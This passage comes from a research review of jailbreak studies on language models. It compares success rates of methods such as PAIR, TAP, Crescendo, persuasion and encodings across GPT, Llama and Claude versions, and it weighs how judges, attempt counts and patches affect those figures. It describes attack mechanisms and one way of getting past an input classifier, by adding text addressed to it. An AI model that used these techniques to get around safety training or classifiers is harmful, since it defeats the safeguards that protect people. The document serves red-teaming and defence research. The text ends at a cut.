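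Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, compared old prompts with newly generated ones on three snapshots of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in March, June and November 2023. For each of the 390 questions that Shen and colleagues had used, Takemoto tried 24 handwritten prompts from their collection and counted a success if any of them worked. To generate new prompts, Takemoto had the target model rephrase the question in milder terms, then sent the new version as a fresh request. This method allowed up to 25 attempts per question, from five starting points, and stopped at the first success.

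The handwritten prompts succeeded for 77.2% of the questions on the March version, 66.1% on the June version and 51.3% on the November version. The rephrasing method stayed above 80% throughout. Sending each plain question 25 times to the November version succeeded for 34.4% of the questions, so the old prompts as a set still helped somewhat.

This comparison is fairer than most because both methods had about the same number of tries and the rephrasing method used the target's answers only to decide when to stop. However, OpenAI could have patched the handwritten prompts, which had been public for months, but not the rephrasing method, which Takemoto published after OpenAI had released all three snapshots. The steady rate means that OpenAI's updates didn't happen to stop the rephrasing method, but it isn't evidence that the method would survive a patch aimed at it.

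Some of the successes may also have been answers to questions that rephrasing had made harmless. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a rephrasing attack with the same settings on three small models with public weights. Its success rate was 66% to 100% under a judge that only looked for refusal words. Under a stricter judge that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were, it was 64% on one model and at most 4% on the other two. Takemoto's judge, GPT-3.5, checked whether the reply directly answered the original question, which is stricter than looking for refusals but can still count vague answers as successes.

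In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), later retitled *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues repeated their tests every two weeks, sending 160 questions to whichever versions OpenAI was then offering as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a newer version on 16 February 2024, every attack except PAIR succeeded less often. Handwritten prompts largely stopped working, as did most attacks that disguise the request, for example by encoding it.

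PAIR revises its prompt after each reply, guided by a model that scores the answers. Two other attacks, TAP and GPTFuzz, became only slightly less effective. TAP works like PAIR but discards unpromising prompts before sending them, while GPTFuzz makes random changes to handwritten templates. GPTFuzz's prompts are close variants of public ones, so its small decline is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that small edits made many disabled prompts work again.

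The decline Chu and colleagues saw in February may have come from changes made three months earlier, in the November version, rather than from a new patch. Shen and colleagues and Takemoto had both already found the November version harder to jailbreak, but the GPT-3.5 name pointed to the June 2023 version until the February switch, which skipped the November version.

GPT-4's results changed less, with small declines for one handwritten prompt and one encoding. The model name referred to the same version throughout, so this comparison is a control rather than a retest on an updated model. It suggests that results vary little from one fortnight to the next when the model stays the same.

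### Whole methods decline too

Chu and colleagues included three successive Llama models of similar size in their main tests. They generated new prompts for each model. The rates below are shares of the 160 questions.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain question) | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| AIM, a handwritten prompt | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | 41% | 31% | 25% |
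| DrAttack, which splits the request into fragments | 45% | 35% | 32% |
| LAA, a template plus a random search for a suffix | 88% | 88% | 55% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |

PAIR's lead over the plain question shrank from 17 percentage points to 2, and TAP's from 13 to 4, because the newer models answered more plain questions. The two attacks' own success rates were almost as stable as on GPT-3.5. Although PAIR could revise its prompt up to 50 times and the plain question got only one try, writing new prompts for Llama 3.1 brought PAIR almost no gain on average.

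The average probably masks some gains on the more harmful questions, because it also includes questions that models usually answer without a jailbreak. The eight models in the study answered 86% of plain questions about political activities, and jailbreaks often lowered that rate. On Llama 3.1, the success rate for these questions across all the attacks was 44%. For questions about malicious software, the rate was 15% for plain questions across the eight models and 19% for the attacks on Llama 3.1. PAIR may therefore still have helped with requests that Llama 3.1 would otherwise have refused.

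Translation into Zulu became more effective with each newer model, though it never worked as well as a plain English question. This fits Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization, since the newer models were presumably better at Zulu.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 methods, including PAIR, Crescendo, DeepInception and DAN prompts, on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same family. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the more complicated prompts, so a low success rate doesn't always reflect better safety training.

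Fang and colleagues provide the most detailed results across models. They first ran each of their 30 rebuilt attacks under the original paper's conditions, using the same target model where possible. On average, the rebuilt attacks came within 5.7 percentage points of the published success rates. PAIR, for instance, reached 64% on GPT-4, compared with a published rate of 62%. The older models had evidently not become much harder to jailbreak since the original tests. However, the agreement is partly a result of the procedure, because the system retried any attack that fell more than 10 points short of its published rate.

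They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same judge and the AdvBench requests. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. On gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, it was 9.1%, and half of the attacks never succeeded. Release date alone doesn't explain these differences, since Alibaba's Qwen3-14B is newer than GPT-4o but was almost as vulnerable, at 71.4%.

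The average for GPT-5.1 combines attacks that failed completely with attacks that nearly always worked. The table compares some of these extreme results with the rebuilt attacks' results on older models.

| Attack | First published | Older model | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 2023 | 42% (GPT-4) | 0% |
| TAP | 2023 | 86% (GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Alphabet Index Mapping | 2025 | 88% (GPT-4) | 0% |
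| AIR | 2024 | 100% (GPT-4o) | 78% |
| JAIL-CON, first version | 2025 | 78% (GPT-4o) | 90% |
| JAIL-CON, second version | 2025 | 91% (GPT-4o) | 94% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the results on older models follow each paper's own settings, and those for AIR and JAIL-CON also use a different set of requests. Even so, only a very large difference in settings could turn 86% into zero. These results contradict the simple claim that patches stop strings while techniques keep working, because TAP writes new prompts for each target and still failed on every request.

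The attacks that worked were not clearly newer than those that failed. AIR, which packages a request in a structured format over several messages, worked even though it was about a year old when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Alphabet Index Mapping, which disguises words as numbers, was newer but failed. The two JAIL-CON attacks appeared weeks before GPT-5.1, so OpenAI may not have had time to respond to them.

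Fang and colleagues also compare attacks that use the target's answers to revise their prompts with attacks that draw random variants. On GPT-4, the feedback attacks succeeded 71.5% of the time and the random-variant attacks 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8% for feedback and 50.9% for random variants. But only five of the 30 attacks use random sampling, and two of those are the JAIL-CON attacks. The other three average about 24% on GPT-5.1, so the reversal is weak evidence that random sampling holds up better than feedback on newer models.

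The packaging results are somewhat more informative. Attacks that cast the request as code, a query or a structured document averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1, compared with 26.0% for attacks that scramble or disguise it. Without JAIL-CON, the average for scrambling and disguise falls to about 11%. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants are more vulnerable to structured requests because they have to handle them reliably. That would fit the idea that techniques last longer when they exploit behaviour users want. However, only three attacks use this packaging, and they averaged just 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b. Fang and colleagues didn't measure whether that model also refuses harmless requests in the same formats more often.

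In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran eleven single-message attacks on eight models with public weights. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and structured wrappers 32.8%. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules and small changes to the text did so only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, hardly more than the 11.1% for plain requests. Maple and colleagues note that the rate for encodings may be low partly because models couldn't decode the request. They didn't run the same tests on older models, so the results can't be used to tell which attacks have become less effective.

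Three of the five larger models in the benchmark, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one. They may have recognised features of the jailbreaks, as the November version of GPT-3.5 seems to have done when it refused to add one and one. They may also have misunderstood the altered prompts, or the judge may have misread their answers. The results don't show which explanation is right. Averages can also hide dangerous exceptions. For example, FAR.AI found that an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

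### The idea or the prompts inside it

A method can fail on a new model because its idea no longer works or because the tester reused old text. Huang and colleagues appear to have generated their 660 prompts once, using Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o-mini where a method needed a model, and then sent the same prompts to all 12 models. When PAIR is used this way, it doesn't revise its prompts in response to the new model, so the test covers only the reuse of old strings.

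Chu and colleagues measured how much the success rate drops when prompts are copied this way. They generated prompts against Vicuna, a model with few safeguards, and sent them unchanged to seven other models. The table compares the average success rates of these prompts with those of prompts made separately for each of the seven.

| Attack | Prompts made for each model | Prompts copied from Vicuna |
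|---|---|---|
| LAA | 83% | 60% |
| TAP | 62% | 52% |
| PAIR | 58% | 38% |
| DrAttack | 58% | 43% |
| GPTFuzz | 51% | 36% |

PAIR's copied prompts did no better than the plain question, which succeeded 39% of the time. Copying reduced success most for LAA on Llama 2, from 88% with prompts made for that model to 21% with copied ones. Testing only the copied prompts would have made Llama 2 seem fairly resistant to LAA.

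Copying therefore probably explains some of the low rates that Huang and colleagues found, but it doesn't easily explain why newer models had lower rates than older ones, since most of the older models also received prompts made with a different model. Maple and colleagues' benchmark has a similar limitation. They didn't adapt the prompts to each target, and they chose the settings for each attack by testing it on three models, only one of which was among the eight in the benchmark.

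Fang and colleagues come closer to testing the methods themselves, because attacks such as PAIR and TAP query each new target and write prompts for it. But their system copies the templates and instructions from each attack's paper word for word, so TAP generated new prompts for GPT-5.1 using instructions from 2023. None of these studies revised an attack for newer models, whereas Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks for them.

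Such details can greatly affect an attack's success rate. Fang and colleagues rebuilt each of five attacks twice, once from its paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. For GTA, which places the request in a game-theory scenario, using the code raised the rate by 48.6 percentage points. Both versions used the same idea, so an attack can lose much of its success for reasons that have little to do with its idea.

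TAP's failure on GPT-5.1 probably reflects its particular implementation rather than the broader technique of revising prompts in response to feedback. The other five attacks of this type still averaged about 32% success. Four of them also wrap the request in a context, as TAP does, so that general type of packaging probably isn't the cause either.

Some techniques leave so little room for rewording that the distinction between technique and string hardly matters. Base64, a standard computer encoding, always turns a given text into the same string. An attacker can change the text around the encoded request but not the encoding. So when Base64 and similar attacks became less effective on GPT-3.5 in February 2024, the decline affected a whole technique, narrowly defined, and not only particular prompts.

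PAIR's results on Llama 3.1 are the best evidence here that an adaptable method can also become less effective. Chu and colleagues generated PAIR's prompts for that model, so copied prompts can't explain the decline. However, they used PAIR's original instructions, and better ones might have restored some of its lead over asking the question plainly.

Chu and colleagues put Prompt-Guard, a small input classifier, in front of the models and found that it mainly stopped methods that reuse old text. GPTFuzz's success rate fell from 55% to 1%, and the handwritten prompts and most other methods that start from them also fell to about zero. PAIR, which needs no such starting text, fell only from 61% to 53%. GPTFuzz had been fairly stable through OpenAI's update, so random changes to an old template may get past one defense but fail almost completely against another.

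### Why the rates don't form one curve

Plotting success rates from papers published in different years against time can show a misleading trend. PAIR's success rate by request on GPT-4 was 64% in Fang and colleagues' test, 76% in the Crescendo study, 80% in Chu and colleagues' and 84.6% in Takemoto's. The Crescendo study's rate by run was 40%. PAIR could seem to be improving or declining on GPT-4, depending on which figures one chose and how one dated them. The studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, and not always the same version of GPT-4.

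The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. Huang and colleagues applied several published judging methods to up to 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini, after removing obvious refusals. Human annotators counted 22% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. The paper's reported precision and recall imply success rates of 92% under Chu and colleagues' method, 34% under HarmBench's, and 8% under StrongREJECT's, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is.

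These differences would be smaller on an ordinary set of answers, because judges usually agree about obvious refusals. The annotators also followed Huang and colleagues' own definition, which requires a complete answer to the original question. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge, rather than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and reported 94.8% agreement with human labels on 640 answers. Still, a method could appear to lose most of its effectiveness between two papers only because the second used a stricter judge.

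The judge can also change which attack looks best. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translation into less widely used languages ranked first of eight attacks, with a success rate of 96.0%, when the judge checked only for words of refusal. With the stricter judge it ranked last, at 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected answers had just translated the request back into English. A plot of the best attack each year could therefore switch from one technique to another because the judge changed.

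Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, rephrasing beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points when rephrasing could produce up to 25 answers and DeepInception only one. When each could produce at most five, rephrasing trailed by 50 percentage points. For that second comparison, they also reduced rephrasing's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not account for the whole change.

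Repeating plain requests also inflated the success rate, as it had for Chouldechova and colleagues. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when Nguyen and colleagues sent each one once. When they sent each one 100 times, every request succeeded at least once according to the judge that checked for refusal words, and half did according to the stricter judge.

Using the same questions doesn't make two studies comparable either. Shen and colleagues found that the November version of GPT-3.5 answered the 390 plain questions in 41.6% of attempts. Takemoto sent the same questions to the same version 25 times each and got at least one answer to only 34.4% of them. With the same judge and settings, the second figure should be at least as high as the first, apart from chance. The judges or settings must have differed enough to outweigh the extra attempts.

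A judge's error rates on one set of answers may not apply to another, so they can't always be used to correct its results. When Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of answers in the whole benchmark, even if every one were safe. It flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks. The benchmark probably contained a much larger share of obvious refusals than the validation set, and these are easy to judge, so the validation figures can't be used to correct the benchmark results.

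Changing the judge model can have a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues ran the StrongREJECT method with GPT-5.1 as the judge, it detected none of the successful jailbreaks. A research group that upgraded its judge this way could report that every attack had stopped working, even if the target model hadn't changed.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Fang and colleagues used the same requests and judge for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.1, so the fall from 78.8% to 29.5% probably reflects a real difference between the models, even if the judge made more mistakes on one than the other. The MLCommons benchmarks don't allow the same comparison over time. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version and by 7.6 in the 2026 version, but the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. Maple and colleagues warn against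 treating the difference as evidence that models have become safer.

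## Fixed prompts against adapted techniques on 2026 models

Two studies from 2026 compare old attacks with newly written or revised ones on the same recent models. One tested Anthropic's models with fixed templates, freshly worded prompts and automated searches. The other used a coding agent to improve 47 published attacks and compared the new versions with the originals.

### Templates, persuasion and tree search

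In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An automatic scorer flagged possible jailbreaks, which counted only if at least four of a panel of five language models judged the answer harmful.

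The fixed attacks apply one of six ready-made transformations to every request, such as an encoding, a cipher, DAN-style role-play or the layout of an encyclopaedia article. In the persuasion attack, an attacker model rewrites each request using a strategy such as an appeal to authority, then sends the result once without seeing the target's response. The other two attacks, TAP and PAIR, revise their prompts based on the target's answers.

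| Attack | What counts as one attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | One request in one of six templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | One reworded request | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP | A whole tree search for one request | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR, incomplete | A whole series of revisions for one request | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |

Testing the six fixed templates on every request took 46,956 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The templates succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, so together they worked on at most 1.0% and 0.2% of requests, respectively. A single persuasion prompt did better on both models, although on Fable 5 the difference was only 33 successes to 17.

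TAP could make many more attempts per request, but this probably explains only part of its lead. With Franco's settings, a search that starts from one prompt can send up to 3, 9 and 12 prompts at its three levels, or 24 in all. If 24 template prompts each had an independent 0.17% chance of success on Opus 4.8, at least one would succeed on about 4.0% of requests, less than half of TAP's 8.5%. On Fable 5, the same calculation gives 0.9%, compared with TAP's 5.0%.

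Franco concludes that adaptive attacks now account for most of the remaining risk, but "adaptive" can mean that an attack rewords each request or that it adjusts to the target's answers. The persuasion attack only rewords requests. On Fable 5.1, it succeeded almost as often as TAP, so rewording alone achieved most of what a full search did on that model. On Fable 5, persuasion hardly worked, while TAP did.

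Even TAP seems to rely less on feedback than its design suggests. Slightly more than half of its successes on each Fable model came at the first of its three steps, before the attacker model in the standard version of TAP has seen an answer. The share is approximate because Franco's step counts don't quite match the final totals.

The results fit the claim that techniques outlast strings. TAP dates from December 2023 and the persuasion attack from January 2024, and both still worked some of the time after developers had more than two years to respond. But the fixed templates use different techniques from the persuasion attack. Encoding may fail on these models as a technique, regardless of how the attacker words the rest of the prompt. Franco would have needed to compare a fixed persuasion template with the freshly written persuasion prompts to separate the effect of technique from that of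 wording.

The results also don't include a success rate for the plain requests. Some of these ask for legal, medical or financial advice that a model might give without a jailbreak.

### Why the newest model did worst

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the easiest to jailbreak. Persuasion and TAP together succeeded in 8.2% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 2.7% on Fable 5. On Fable 5, persuasion nearly met the definition of a technique that no longer works, at least for an attacker with one try per request. It succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1, the next release. If that change is real, a technique can nearly stop working on one model and recover on the next without being improved.

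Fable 5 was the most resistant model however many of the five judges had to agree. The weakest was Fable 5.1 when at least three had to agree and Opus 4.8 when one or two were enough. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. An earlier version of the study used three judges, including one that confirmed nearly everything, and gave TAP a success rate of 11.5% on Opus 4.8. With the five-judge panel, that rate fell to 8.5%.

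Fable 5 also returned an empty answer to 44% of the persuasion and TAP attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Classifiers probably blocked some of these attempts. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, reports that those two models differ only in their classifiers. When Franco counted only attempts that drew an answer, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. The persuasion rates remained far apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%.

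Franco therefore attributes much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP to declining to answer, and regards only the persuasion result as a real loss of robustness. This distinction helps explain where a model's protection comes from. But an empty answer is still a failure for the attacker, so the rates over all attempts better measure whether a technique works.

Franco also changed the attacker model between rounds, which is a more serious problem. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model wrote those for Fable 5.1. Both had their refusals removed. A better attacker model could have raised the success rate on Fable 5.1 even if Fable 5.1 was no weaker than the earlier targets. In the TAP run on Fable 5.1, the attacker model also scored the target's answers to guide its own search, whereas a separate model did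 the scoring in the earlier runs.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped all attacks about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than TAP. This is not very convincing, because a persuasion attack depends on a single prompt. The quality of the writing may therefore matter more than in TAP, which can discard a bad prompt and try another. Franco also notes that TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker can't explain. That is good evidence that the target changed, but it doesn't show how much of the increase elsewhere came from the target.

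Anthropic's own tests give some support to the persuasion result. Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, and handled conversations of several turns about as well as Mythos 5. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved its handling of both. Franco used the API and did not model such additions, so attacks may succeed less often on the website.

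Franco could settle the question simply by sending the prompts written for Fable 5.1 to Fable 5 unchanged, since persuasion prompts don't depend on the target's answers. Any difference in results would then come from the models, apart from chance and errors by the scorer or judges. Franco acknowledges that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but has not done so.

Missing runs limit the comparison further. PAIR covered only 27 of the 55 subcategories of harm on Fable 5, where a software error stopped it, and 38 on Opus 4.8. Franco abandoned PAIR on Fable 5.1 because of its cost and never ran the fixed templates on that model. We therefore don't know whether old templates also became more effective on Fable 5.1, where persuasion worked best. If they did, the model may just have become more permissive, and the result would be weak evidence that techniques outlast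 strings.

### Revising 47 published attacks

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, begin with the idea that an attack can stop working before the mechanisms behind it do. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods, most of them from 2023 to 2025, into runnable programs. A coding agent then revised each program, tested it on target models and used the results to revise it again. The agent also combined pairs of attacks and built ten new ones without a designated attack to start from.

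The agent developed the attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and four models: Qwen3.7-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Another DeepSeek model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Two people checked 100 answers and agreed with its judgments on 95 and 96 of them.

The original attacks succeeded on an average of 18.8% of requests, and the revised versions on 47.3%. Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks. Because many of the originals, such as PAIR and TAP, already write new prompts, the comparison measures the effect of adapting a method rather than of rewording a prompt.

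The average combines very different results across models. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four, the mean success rate rose only from 5.3% to 13.4%, while on the other three together it rose from about 23% to 59%. Both increases were roughly 2.5-fold, but 34 of the 47 revised attacks still succeeded on no more than 10% of requests to Luna. Some attacks were less successful on Luna after revision. PAIR fell from 6% to zero, and Adversarial Tales, a role-play attack from January 2026, fell from 40% to 4%.

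Success on the development requests could overstate the improvement, because the agent kept revisions that did well on them. Ma and colleagues therefore stopped the revisions and tested a selection on 50 requests from another collection, StrongREJECT. They used the same four models and three that had not been used in development (Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax M3). The figures below are averages of their results.

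| Attacks | Development requests, 4 models | New requests, all 7 models | New requests, 3 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best originals | 50.2% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
| Five best revised attacks | 85.1% | 73.4% | 66.1% |
| All 11 selected new attacks | 91.8% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
| Crescendo, unrevised | 45.5% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

The selected new attacks include the five revised ones, three combinations and three built without a parent. Most of their advantage remained on new requests and unseen models, so the gains did not come only from fitting the development set. However, the original and revised attacks in the table mostly use different techniques, because Ma and colleagues chose the best of each group separately. Only Puzzler appears in both groups, and it succeeded on 26.9% of the new requests before revision and 70.0% after.

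Crescendo, the gradual multi-turn escalation from April 2024, offers the clearest evidence that an old technique can remain useful. Without revision, it succeeded on 42.0% of the new requests across the seven models, from 20% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 68% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also outperformed Echo Chamber on the development requests, 45.5% to 33.0%, although Echo Chamber's inventors reported the opposite order. The results don't include a measurement from before these models' developers responded to Crescendo.

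The persuasion attack that worked well on Fable 5.1 did much worse here. It succeeded on an average of 0.5% of requests before revision, and the revised version reached 14.5%. The studies used different attacker models, requests and judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The persuasion result on Fable 5.1 may be due more to an unusual weakness in that model, or an unusually good attacker, than to the lasting strength of persuasion.

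### Revived techniques or new ones

The revised attacks are evidence that techniques last only if they are still the same techniques. Ma and colleagues instructed the agent to preserve each attack's central mechanism, but it could change almost everything else, including the search procedure, the helper models and the number of exchanges with the target. The success rate of Cognitive Overload, an attack from 2023, rose from 0.5% to 95.0% after revision. The original idea may have contributed, but since the attack had almost completely failed before, much of its success probably came from what the agent added.

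The mechanisms that the new attacks share support the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues kept 65 attacks from all three processes and broke them down into 364 mechanisms, the most widely reused of which appears in 35 attacks. At most 25 of these 35 could have come from combination or from scratch, so at least ten are revised attacks. Ten methods from separate papers are unlikely to have originally shared the same mechanism, so the agent probably added it to most of them. Some of the improvement credited to many old techniques may therefore come from one newer technique that they now share.

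The attacks built without a parent make attribution even harder, because they succeeded on an average of 83.2% of the development requests, far more than the revised attacks. The agent could consult the existing attacks and its records of earlier trials when building them. But since it could build such strong attacks without being told to preserve an old idea, the success of a revised attack is weak evidence that the old idea was responsible.

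A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating what the published attacks contribute, because it kept the target, agent, judge and message limit the same. Ma and colleagues had a coding agent attack Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 requests, with up to ten messages to the target for each. The agent succeeded on 5 requests without an attack library, 10 with the original attacks, and 15 with both the original and evolved attacks.

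The published attacks therefore seem to have helped, but only once the agent could adapt them. On the first message, the agent succeeded on 4 of 20 requests without a library and 2 with the original attacks. With so few requests, differences of this size could be due to chance. A second agent benefited less, going from 6 successes without a library to 10 with the full one. Ma and colleagues did not report testing that agent with only the original attacks.

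In a larger test with the full library, the same agent succeeded on all 50 StrongREJECT requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of those to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% of those to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with FAR.AI's leaderboard, where no jailbreak reached the 75% threshold on that model, because the two tests measured different things. The threshold required one jailbreak to work across many requests, whereas Ma and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of up to ten different messages worked. A model can therefore resist every universal jailbreak in a test and still answer every request from an attacker who tries different approaches. Ma and colleagues also note that the agent may have benefited from weaknesses that GPT-5.6 Sol shares with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of their development models.

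### What a fair comparison would hold constant

In both studies, the adapted attacks have advantages that the fixed ones lack. A fair comparison would use the same technique, number of attempts, attacker model and judge for both kinds of attack.

The number of attempts should mean the number of prompts sent to the target. Franco counts a whole TAP search as one attempt, which makes TAP look more efficient than it is. Ma and colleagues limit the number of messages in their last experiments, but not the work the helper models do between messages. The limit also leaves out development work, which someone who copies an old prompt does not do. Each revision took almost seven hours on average and 156 calls to language models.

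*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) shows how much the message limit can matter on a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Its attack, which revises prompts using detailed feedback from a judge, succeeded on 14% of AdvBench requests with 5 messages to the target and on 31% with 40. If each set of five messages had an independent 14% chance of success, eight sets would have succeeded on about 70% of requests. The attack evidently kept failing on the same difficult requests. A study comparing two attacks therefore has to run both with the same limit, because a simple formula can't correct for unequal attempts.

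Using the same attacker model matters most when prompts are newly written. A 2026 model may write better persuasion prompts than a 2024 model given the same instructions, which would make the technique seem more effective even if the targets hadn't changed. The tester should therefore use one attacker for every target and keep the prompts. Judges should see the request and the answer but not the name of the attack. The tester should set the threshold for success before looking at the results.

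A suitable experiment could take one narrowly defined technique and give every method ten prompts per request:

| Method | New wording | Feedback from the target |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request, repeated | No | No |
| Ten published templates of the technique | No | No |
| Ten new prompts written in advance | Yes | No |
| Ten prompts revised after each answer | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the second and third methods would show what new wording adds, and comparing the third and fourth would show what feedback adds. The published templates should differ from one another, because ten copies of one template would give the old wording less variety than the new. People who don't know which prompts succeeded should check that the new prompts still use the technique. For an attack like those in *RedDarwin*, a fifth method could give the same agent the same development time but not the old technique,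 to show how much of the gain comes from the agent.

The experiment would need many requests, because when the true success rate is 4%, a set of 50 requests produces no successes about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). Several of the rates on Anthropic's models are lower than 4%. Franco's set of 7,826 requests is large enough to measure such rates. To judge a patch, the tester would have to run the experiment before and after it.

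TAP, a search method from 2023, still succeeded on 25% of requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from late 2026, using 40 messages per request. The reported comparison doesn't include old fixed prompts. Neither Franco nor Ma and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and results from earlier models are a poor guide to them. Persuasion's success rate changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests that even a minor release may alter how well a technique works.

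## Whether a patch can stop a whole technique

If the surface-form argument is right, a patch blocks little beyond the prompts a developer has seen and their close variants. But developers can patch a jailbreak in several places, and some kinds of patch don't depend on the prompt's wording.

| Kind of patch | What it recognises | Does it depend on the prompt's surface form? |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | Words or character patterns in the prompt | Entirely |
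| Input classifier | Resemblance to prompts in its training data | Often, depending on the examples |
| Safety training | Resemblance to requests the model has learned to refuse | Often, depending on the examples |
| Separation of system and user instructions | Who wrote an instruction | No |
| Output classifier | Harmful content in the answer | No, but it depends on the answer's surface form |
| Removal of an interface feature | A type of request that the service no longer accepts | No |

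GPT-4 probably resisted Skeleton Key because it separates system instructions from user instructions. This separation protects only products that keep users from editing the system message, and even there the model may treat a user message that looks like a policy file as system instructions.

### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how broad a patch a developer can make after seeing one example of an attack. It used six attacks and an altered version of each, to imitate an attacker who changes a jailbreak after a patch.

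| Attack | Version the developer saw | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Prompts that a model revises after each reply | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Request hidden in a table or program to complete | Request hidden in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Warnings in place of refusals | Also asks for an opening that expresses agreement |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Many examples of compliance | More examples |
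| Crescendo | Gradual escalation | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or number codes | Morse code |

Peng and colleagues had a language model read one successful prompt from each attack, summarise its strategy and try 1,000 times to write a similar prompt for other harmful requests. They used these prompts and a set of harmless ones to build five defences. The best was an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, which they trained further and set to refuse about as many harmless prompts as before. It cut the success rate of new prompts from the same attacks by 99.6%, and that of altered versions of those attacks by 93.6%, on average across GPT-4o and two small models with public weights.

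If each attempt takes the same effort, these cuts give an R of about 250 for new prompts and 16 for altered ones. A classifier that had only memorised six strings would have left both values close to 1. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that patches must be shallow, since a developer who has seen one string can make other wordings of the same idea much harder to use.

Much of this breadth came from the generated prompts. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the observed prompts, the attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered versions. With all the generated prompts, the rate fell to about 1.3%. A developer can therefore get a narrow patch or a broad one from the same published jailbreak, depending on how they use it.

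The results for word filters fit the surface-form argument better. For each known prompt, a language model wrote a character pattern that matched it but not a set of harmless prompts. These filters cut the success of new prompts from the same attacks more than 15-fold, probably because an attack program reuses much of its own text. But on the altered versions, they lost considerably more of their effect than the trained classifier did.

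A determined attacker could use stronger attacks than these altered versions. Peng and colleagues generated the test prompts in advance, so PAIR and Crescendo could not adjust their prompts to the new classifier. Some changes were also small, such as adding more examples to a many-shot prompt. At a success rate of 1.3%, an attacker who could keep producing equally good prompts would need only about 77 attempts on average to succeed once.

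Peng and colleagues could not get many-shot prompts past the original Llama Guard until they added text addressed to the classifier. This worked because the classifier is itself a language model that follows instructions. They warn that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may find similar weaknesses in it.

The test of harmless prompts was also rather easy. It used ordinary questions from WildChat, few of which are likely to be in Morse code or to ask for a change in the model's rules. A classifier that blocked every encoded prompt could do well on this test but would wrongly block requests to decode harmless messages.

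### Turning a technique into training data

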